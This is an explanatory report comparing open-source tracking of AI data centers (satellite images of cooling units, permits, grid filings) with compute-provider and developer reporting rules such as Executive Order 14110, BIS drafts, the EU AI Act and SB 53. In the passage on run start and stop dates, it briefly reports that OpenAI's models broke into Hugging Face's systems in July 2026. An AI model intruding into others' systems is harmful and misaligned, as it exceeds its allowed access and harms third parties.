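# What satellite images, permits and other open sources reveal about frontier AI training, compared with reports from compute providers

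## What a government would need to know about a large training run

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It usually occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months. In the first stage, pre-training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts large bodies of text and other data well. In the next, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the software makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Running the finished model to answer users is a separate activity, called inference, but it uses much the same machines.

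Governments that want early notice of frontier training runs can get it from provider reports or from open-source tracking. In a provider report, a compute provider tells a government about its large clusters, its customers or the training runs it hosts. Open-source tracking means estimating what AI companies build and run from information anyone can lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, permits, requests for grid connections, chip sales, financing and hiring. Both approaches use the amount of computation as a proxy for risk, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges. But they have a practical advantage, because rules aimed only at frontier-scale computing affect few AI firms and few providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that this removes much of the worry about regulatory burden.

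### Who takes part in a run

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a convenient example because its tenant, OpenAI, has discussed it publicly. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5 there on Nvidia GB200 systems in Oracle's cloud. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at its Stargate site in Texas.

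Nvidia makes the chips used at Abilene, Crusoe builds the data center, Oracle owns the computing hardware, and OpenAI rents it. A utility normally supplies the electricity, but here Crusoe took over part of that job. It applied for a permit for its own 360 MW power plant on the site five months before the public announcement of Stargate, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The plan was to start on gas burned on site and connect to the grid later.

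Elsewhere one company may fill several of these roles. Google designs its own chips, owns data centers full of them and trains its models through its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Amazon owns a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic. SpaceX builds data centers for its own AI arm, SpaceXAI, but it also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of that arm's direct competitors, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, and much of the public data on these sites comes from it.)

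Whom a government has to ask depends on who owns the computers and who trains on them. A rule that covered only cloud companies would miss a developer that trains on machines it owns. For that reason, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) allows its definition of "compute provider" to include firms that use large clusters in-house. This report also uses the term in that wider sense, to mean a company that owns or operates AI data centers, whether it runs them for itself or rents them to others. A developer that rents may use several providers. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists Microsoft, AWS, CoreWeave and Oracle among the company's suppliers, along with several chip and energy firms, so a complete account from any one of them would cover only part of what OpenAI runs.

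### The questions, from easiest to hardest

For someone outside the companies, the difficulty rises roughly in this order:

1. Where is the site?
2. When does it open?
3. How much power does it have?
4. Which chips does it hold, and how many?
5. Who uses them?
6. Do they train models or serve them?
7. How large is a given run, and when did it begin?

A government would need to know a site's location, opening date, power and chips, which describe its capacity, and then its user, the kind of work and the particular run, which describe its use. A fair way to judge evidence about AI data centers is by how far it gets through this list, from the location of the site to the particular run.

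Even the easier facts to establish, such as opening dates and chip counts, can be ambiguous. A large campus has several opening dates because its owner switches on one building at a time. In March 2026 Abilene had two buildings in service and six more due that year, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Chip counts are ambiguous because product names are used loosely. One Nvidia GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, and a standard rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs, so misreading a press release can put the count off by a factor of two. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, industry sources who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

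The user is harder to identify, since developers and cloud companies often keep the terms for a given building secret. The user can also change. When Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene from about 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, Reuters reported that Meta might lease the space instead, though no one had confirmed this at the time.

Knowing who uses a data center doesn't reveal whether they are using it for training or inference. OpenAI had started both at Abilene within about a month of the first racks arriving in mid-2025, according to *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* (2025). The type of hardware also does little to distinguish the two. In *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, Nvidia's Eassa names the same two families of Nvidia systems for training and deploying GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 runs on GB200 racks for users, Nvidia reports,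 and OpenAI also trained it on GB200 systems.

It can be hard to tell which model a public remark about training refers to. On 12 March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure summit that the company was training at Abilene what he expected to be the best model in the world. A commentator's page, *GPT 6*, interprets this as a reference to GPT-6. But by the end of April OpenAI was describing GPT-5.5 as its latest model and a product of Abilene, so he may have meant that one. A run can also span more than one site. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters.

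### Units

FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and measures its size, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of chips. In these figures, 1e26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took around 5e26 FLOP to train. A law can use these units to set a reporting threshold, the size of run or cluster above which a company must report.

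Chips differ in speed, so comparing sites requires a common measure. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip at 8-bit precision, or about 1.98e15 FLOP/s. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that figure, but only for calculations that can skip zeros, which training generally does not do. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier runs now use 8-bit precision, a compact number format.

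One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is enough power for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It is important to know whether a reported figure is for IT power, which is the most the computing equipment alone can draw, or facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility capacity to IT capacity is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). Without better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. A data center with 1 GW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4 therefore has about 714 MW for its computers.

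Abilene's figures are reasonably consistent on this scheme. Epoch AI puts the site at 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates facility power at 147 MW per building, or 1,176 MW for eight buildings, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.4. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) suggests that 400,000 of Nvidia's current GPUs could fill the whole complex. Dividing 1,019,000 by 400,000 makes each GPU equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

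### How long a run takes

Size, chips and time are tied together by simple arithmetic:

duration in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical top speed that training achieves. It never comes near 100%, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents has a peak speed of about 1.98e20 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 35%, it performs about 6.9e19 useful operations per second. A run of 1e26 FLOP would therefore take about 1.44 million seconds, or 17 days, and a run of 5e26 FLOP would take about 84 days. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run was about the larger size and used about that many H100-equivalents.

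Utilization is the soft spot in the calculation, because companies seldom publish it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training and less for RL, which spends much of its time generating text. Their range suits the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips, so 35% is an optimistic figure without being a ceiling. The same cluster at lower utilization gives:

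| Utilization | Days for 1e26 FLOP | Days for 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 17 | 84 |
| 25% | 23 | 117 |
| 15% | 39 | 195 |

Training time also depends on the number format. An H100 runs half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so a developer training in 16-bit at 35% utilization would need 33 days for the smaller run.

How much warning a government gets depends heavily on the size of the site. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. If SpaceXAI gave the whole site to one run at 35% utilization (a generous assumption, since larger clusters are harder to keep busy), the run could reach 1e26 FLOP in a day and a half.

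A run's compute also has a rough upper limit. Training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and algorithms. Nine months on the 100,000-chip cluster, at 35% utilization, comes to about 1.6e27 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the chip count could say with fair confidence that no single run confined to that cluster had used much more compute than this.

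### Capacity and use

This evidence limits the range of what a site could have done, but doesn't show how its chips were used. The cluster in the example might have spent its 84 days on one run of 5e26 FLOP, on hundreds of small experiments, or on answering questions from the public, and the chip count would be the same in each case. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that providers should report large workloads because regulators can learn only so much about how chips are used from where they are and who owns them.

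Spending figures suggest that most of a developer's computing capacity is not used for frontier training runs. Epoch AI's reading of reported figures is that OpenAI's computing spending in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and inference, while Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on the former and $2.7 billion on the latter. Final training runs account for a small share of the research and development spending. Denain and Wu put them at 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax; the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Multiplying OpenAI's two shares would leave about a twentieth of its computing for the runs that produce released models, though the shares come from different years and measure money instead of operations. The share is probably higher at a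 flagship campus than across a company's whole fleet, but outsiders cannot say how much higher.

OpenAI was unusually forthcoming about Astra, but a wide gap remains in what a government would need to know. The company disclosed the approximate number of GPUs and the site, and Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes Nvidia's chief executive on the chip family, Grace Blackwell. Infobae adds that the run lasted 90 to 120 days, but it gives no source and no one has confirmed the duration. If that duration is right and 100,000 of these GPUs equal about 250,000 H100s, utilization between 15% and 35% puts the run at roughly 6e26 to 1.8e27 FLOP, a threefold range.

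Outsiders also depend on the developer to disclose when a training run starts and stops. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back a large RL run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. These dates are public because OpenAI gave them in its *Path to Astra*. The White House also relied on disclosure by the company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the model. An outside count of OpenAI's buildings and chips would have been the same before, during and after the pause.

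## What companies have been required to report

From 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, a presidential order directed the US government to make companies report very large training runs. The Commerce Department drafted two sets of rules to carry it out, but neither seems to have become final. It also sent model developers one compulsory survey, whose answers are confidential. The US record on reporting training runs therefore consists mostly of draft rules, which show what facts officials wanted and how early they expected to get them.

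### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from model developers and from the owners of large computing clusters. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", and companies showing an intent to develop them, had to describe:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against attack
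- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces)
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it

A dual-use foundation model was, roughly, a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that did well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

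Interim thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set its own. Developers had to report a model if training used more than 1e26 operations, or more than 1e23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. A computing cluster was reportable if its machines were in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory reach 1e20 operations per second for AI training.

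The cluster threshold of 1e20 operations per second comes to about 50,500 H100-equivalents, or a twentieth of Abilene. But the order was ambiguous, because it specified neither a number format nor whether to use Nvidia's doubled speeds for calculations that skip zeros. Using the doubled speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, about 25,000 H100s would have met the threshold, while a company that counted in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic could have owned 100,000 without reporting. The run and cluster thresholds are reasonably consistent with each other. A cluster of exactly 1e20 operations per second, at 35% utilization, needs 33 days to perform 1e26 operations.

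Training runs that cross the biological threshold are harder to detect from outside. A thousand H100s at the same utilization would pass 1e23 operations in under two days, and that many chips can go unnoticed in an ordinary data center. A government would have to rely almost entirely on what the developer told it about these models.

The order also didn't expressly ask a cluster's owner who was using it, or a developer which cluster it was using. At Abilene, Oracle would have reported the hardware and OpenAI the run, and officials would have had to match the two themselves. (It is unclear whether a tenant such as OpenAI "possesses" a cluster that it rents.)

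### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

A separate part of section 4.2 dealt with foreigners who train models on rented American computers. It led the Commerce Department (2024) to publish a proposal on 29 January 2024. The proposal would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to report any transaction they knew of with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. Companies would have had 15 days to report after the transaction, or after learning about it.

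The company would have had to report the customer's name, address, ultimate owner, means of payment and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would also have had to report the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and completion dates, the model of the main AI chips and the developer's security practices, including any theft of model weights in the past four years. It would also have had to certify that the report was true and complete. Of the three American texts, only this one would have required a compute provider to report a customer's name and the size and dates of its run in a single document.

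Commerce illustrated the duty with four cases:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines.
- A US company invests in a foreign one, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the recipient will train such a model with them.
- A run begins below the technical conditions, but changes along the way give the US company reason to believe that the model will meet them.
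- A US company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment housed in someone else's building. The company doing the training must report, and the example gives the building's owner no such duty.

Notice could come before training in the first two cases, because the reporting period starts with the deal. In the third, it comes partway through training. Notice could also come after training had ended. For sales through a foreign reseller, the US company had 30 days from the transaction to file, while the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needs only 17 days to perform 1e26 operations.

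The larger gap was that the rule covered only foreign customers, so Oracle would not have had to file anything about OpenAI. Commerce also left the technical conditions for a qualifying model to later rules. The order's interim conditions required both 1e26 operations and training on a cluster capable of 1e20 operations per second, so a customer who spread a run over several smaller clusters would not have met them.

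### Quarterly reports on the next six months

Commerce's second proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, came from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. It would have made the order's reporting duties for developers and cluster owners regular. Any "covered U.S. person" would have had to email BIS each quarter if it planned to conduct a training run of more than 1e26 operations, or to acquire or develop a large cluster, within the next six months. The term included American companies' foreign branches and anyone located in the United States.

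A company's first email to BIS could be short. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, seven days to respond to any request for clarification and 14 days to correct an incomplete filing. A company with nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. BIS defined training to include reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, which matters now that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training.

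BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center, raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and specified that companies should exclude the doubled speeds chips reach by skipping zeros. It still did not specify a number format. Dropping the one-data-center requirement was sensible because developers already train across several clusters, but the draft didn't explain how far apart two halls could be and still share "data center networking".

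This one would have given the earliest warning of all the American texts, but its quarterly calendar leaves a gap for plans that change. A company that filed on 15 April and decided the next day to start a run on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July. By then, an 84-day run, like the Grok 4 example above, would have nine days left. It is hard to judge how often this would happen. Developers usually arrange computing capacity for their largest runs well ahead, but a developer that already has a site the size of Colossus 2 needs no special preparation to pass 1e26 operations.

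The draft was weaker on clusters than on models. The topics it required BIS to ask about were training activities, model weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. This list omitted location and computing power, the two facts that the order had required cluster owners to report, though BIS could have chosen to ask about them.

### What the government collected

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models, without waiting for a final rule. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for studies of how well the country can supply its defence. The September proposal excused companies that had "already submitted complete information" from submitting it again, which suggests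 that at least some answered in full.

BIS did not disclose how many companies received the survey or how many replied, and the Act forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. BIS said the survey went to developers, so a company that owned a large cluster but built no models may never have received it. In September, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. That is a wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, although BIS may have kept the figure vague to protect the respondents.

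President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. What happened to the two proposals is less well documented. In November 2024, the AI law database AGORA listed the quarterly rule as not finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no final version of the cloud rule. The cloud proposal also carried out a 2021 order on cyberattacks, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, but the requirement to report training runs came from the order that Trump rescinded.

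### Rules and proposals in late 2026

The duties now in force fall on developers. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once training has used more than 1e25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that the model will meet it. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing in advance and so can know before training ends. A developer that plans a frontier run should therefore have to notify before the run starts or soon after. If it learned only on passing the threshold, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 35% utilization would have performed another 8e25 operations by the deadline.

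The notification only has to show that the model meets the condition. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the amount of computing used and the training time, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Cloud companies have no duty to confirm either figure.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 1e26 operations. They must publish a report on a new model no later than its release, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so officials may learn of a model between training and release. But developers don't have to report that a run is about to start. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

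The federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, expands voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence or advance clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These checks operate within the companies and do not provide the government with regular reports on training runs.

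When lawmakers and agencies have sought information from data-center operators, they have asked about energy and the environment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill, H.R. 9183, that would require operators of AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would publish the reports without confidential commercial information and could fine an operator whose report was six months late. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has proposed its own yearly survey, Form EIA-872.

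| Measure | Who reports | Trigger | When notice comes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | 1e25 operations | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developer | 1e26 operations | By release; incidents afterwards | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | 1e26 operations | By release; incidents afterwards | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
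| H.R. 9183 | Data-center operator | 50 MW | Yearly | Before House committees |
| Form EIA-872 | Data-center operator | 1 MW of IT capacity | Yearly, for the previous year | Open for comment |

The power thresholds would cover all or nearly all the sites that Order 14110 targeted. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, a cluster of 1e20 operations per second needs about 58 MW of facility power, slightly above the threshold in H.R. 9183. The EIA's threshold is far lower, at roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so increasingly large clusters will fall below a fixed power threshold.

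Utilities may soon have to report as well. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news item relaying an American legal news service, describes a federal register in which utilities would list customers drawing 50 MW or more. It adds that Congress passed a bill on 1 December directing the EIA to include computing loads in one of its existing forms. This second-hand account deserves some caution.

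None of these measures would show the government what a data center's chips are doing. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for mandatory electricity reports that separate training from inference. This would be the first requirement that operators report anything about how their data centers are used. A company such as Google could presumably divide its own consumption this way. A landlord that leases out whole buildings would have to ask its tenants for the figures, and these would still be yearly totals that don't show individual training runs.

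### How data centers have answered energy surveys

No provider's report on a training run is public, so the closest evidence on how reporting requirements work comes from surveys of electricity and water use. Two surveys in Texas within a single year had very different response rates. Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, found that less than a third of companies had replied to a state agency's questions. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95% of projects replied to a much longer survey sent in the autumn by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid.

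The second survey went to 247 projects seeking at least 75 MW from the grid and 214 seeking between 25 and 75 MW. It was at least as demanding as the first. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that it had more than 250 questions, including some on finances and on who controlled the project, and that companies had to attest that their answers were accurate. But Governor Greg Abbott had paused grid approvals for large new data centers until the audit was complete, and ERCOT was to report to his office any project that failed to answer.

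The most likely explanation for the difference is that these companies needed something from the state. The comparison is rough, since the two surveys covered different groups, and a company whose site already has power would have less reason to cooperate. Still, it suggests that a government would do best to tie the duty to report training to something the company still wants, such as a grid connection or a contract.

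Companies can also challenge reporting requirements in court. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, whose sites, like AI data centers, house computers that use a lot of electricity, to report their electricity use every month. The mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group sued in *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public consultation. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey in February, and within days the EIA agreed to withdraw it and destroy the answers it had already received. The court never ruled on whether the agency could compel such reports through the ordinary procedure.

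The EIA has moved more slowly on data centers. EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies on 25 March, in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. It identified 196 companies there and planned to ask each about at least one site. The EIA explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that its clearance for the pilots required answers to be voluntary. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) quotes the agency's administrator as planning a mandatory survey afterwards, this time with public notice and comment.

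The result is a proposed survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency published the proposal on 27 November, expects 1,400 respondents and will take comments until 26 January 2027. The notice doesn't state whether companies would have to answer, and in it the agency promises to publish the results only in aggregate. The survey would run in 2027 and ask about 2026. By then, a frontier training run could have finished and its model could have been on sale for months.

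Companies may also report inaccurate data or be unable to report at all. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centers to report their energy and water use to a central database. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, only a minority did so in the first round, and some member states sent nothing. Many operators lacked the data or had inaccurate figures. Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* quotes an Irish government spokesperson as acknowledging that no member state could supply full information. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes the next round as compromised by confidentiality concerns.

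These failures apply only partly to training reports. The European scheme depends on a large and varied group of operators, many of whom had never measured what the law required. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, all with large technical staffs, and a developer that has budgeted for a run of 1e26 operations knows roughly when it will start and how large it will be. BIS was also prepared to demand much more work from each company. It estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 per company if 15 reported, compared with fewer than nine for each response to the EIA. With so few companies, however, one that refuses to report or misreports can leave a large part of frontier training out of the data, and the energy surveys don't show whether a company would disclose a run it preferred to hide.

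The problem of secrecy applies more directly to reports on training. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and only six projects had agreed by 3 December. In case location was the obstacle, ERCOT offered to replace exact coordinates with the name of the county, but it declined to let companies pick which answers to release. It does not plan to name the projects that refuse. Training reports would contain more sensitive information than records of water use, and the American drafts included a promise of confidentiality from the start. A regulator could still use the reports, but researchers outside government would have little chance to check them.

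## What satellite images show about capacity and construction

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. At a large AI data center, the cooling equipment that removes this heat is usually on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from that equipment, then the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that direct information about power is often scarce and that cooling is a useful clue.

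The estimate starts from objects visible in the images, but its later steps are much less certain because they depend on assumptions about what is inside the building. Images are also good for dating construction, and companies' announcements have sometimes been too optimistic about timing.

### Recognising a data center

From above, a data center is a large building with a flat, often white roof, and so are many warehouses and factories. Epoch AI looks for three features that together tell them apart:

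- Cooling equipment: rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The fans sometimes appear as dark holes.
- Backup generators: usually diesel, in a row along the side of the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China a building often covers it, but cables still come out.

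According to the Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, generators differ from cooling units in having no fans, and a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The guide also warns that layouts vary a lot. A substation next to a data center may serve a different facility, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, a data center's substation may be indoors.

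Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have pixels ten metres across, which is sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Identifying most of the equipment requires a resolution of 50 centimetres, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent, sharp image of one site can cost several thousand dollars. The Federation considers this prohibitive for many researchers, but it would be a small expense for a government.

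### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first has to identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower releases heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller blows air over a coil filled with refrigerant and has many small fans. The chillers at Abilene have 24 each.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on the number of its fans, their diameter and the floor space that the unit takes up. It fitted separate equations for chillers and for cooling towers. Once it has the capacity of one unit, it calculates:

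IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is there because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, which the same equipment has to remove.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document provides a check, because it states that the cooling system can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

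144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is impressive for an estimate from a photograph. However, the comparison only tests the step of estimating cooling capacity from fans.

The next step, estimating IT power from cooling capacity, is less reliable, as Omaha shows. A building's cooling capacity should fall between its IT power and its facility power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so 210.5 MW of cooling should mean at least 175 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts each building's IT power at only 79 MW. Epoch AI's descriptions of its method and of the site don't explain the difference. Google may have installed far more cooling than its computers need, as a reserve for breakdowns and hot days, or the seven towers may serve more than one building. If 79 MW is right, an estimate based only on the fan count and the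 standard formula would be more than twice the building's actual IT power.

### From megawatts to chips

To get from power to chips, Epoch AI divides the IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment need:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The two overheads multiply to 1.74 for the GB200 racks at Abilene.

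Suppose that a building has 100 MW of IT power and contains only these racks. Assuming that each GPU draws up to 1,200 watts, the building holds:

100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 47,900 GPUs

Each of these GPUs performs about 5e15 operations per second, or 2.53 H100-equivalents, which gives about 121,000 for the building.

Abilene provides a rough check on the formula. Its developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI's figure for the site works out to 103 MW of IT power per building, which the formula converts to about 49,300 GPUs. But this agreement may be partly circular, because Epoch AI also uses known chip counts to estimate a site's power.

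The calculation depends heavily on the type of chip, which satellite images don't show. Where a company hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner had bought by then, and assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. The table shows how much computing the same power supports with different chips, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for five buildings or sites. Shackelford is a second Stargate campus, about 20 km from Abilene.

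| Building or site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| Google Omaha, Building 1 (2024) | Google TPUs | 79 MW | 40,000 | 51,000 |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | Nvidia GB200 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 124,000 |
| Google Omaha, Building 3 (2026) | Newer Google TPUs | 79 MW | 111,000 | 141,000 |
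| Shackelford, Building 1 (projected) | Nvidia Rubin | 140 MW | 308,000 | 220,000 |

The figures for China come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and those for the second Texas campus from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). Shackelford should support more than four times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger. The two Omaha buildings have the same estimated power, but the newer one has almost three times the computing capacity.

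The type of chip can determine whether a site crosses a reporting threshold based on computing, such as the roughly 50,500 H100-equivalents in Executive Order 14110. Two sites with 100 MW of IT power each could look the same in photographs, but one with Huawei's chips would fall just short of that threshold, while one with GB200s would exceed it more than twofold.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true value. In other cases it had a different reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using this reference data, though, so the model may be less accurate on new sites. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of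 the true value. Manufacturers' specifications allow for larger errors, up to a factor of two, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it.

If a site's capacity is estimated at 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between roughly 71 and 140 MW. If the chips are GB200s, that range corresponds to 86,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilization, the site would need 10 to 19 days for a 1e26 FLOP training run. This is usually precise enough for a government that wants to know whether a site could host a frontier training run.

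Colossus, xAI's first Memphis data center, is harder to measure than some other sites. It has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for it ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Adding up the power supplied by its substations worked better. The local utility had disclosed that one new substation would supply about 150 MW, and images showed another of roughly the same size, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed this.

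Using several independent clues can narrow the range of power estimates. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power, based on direct reports, cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

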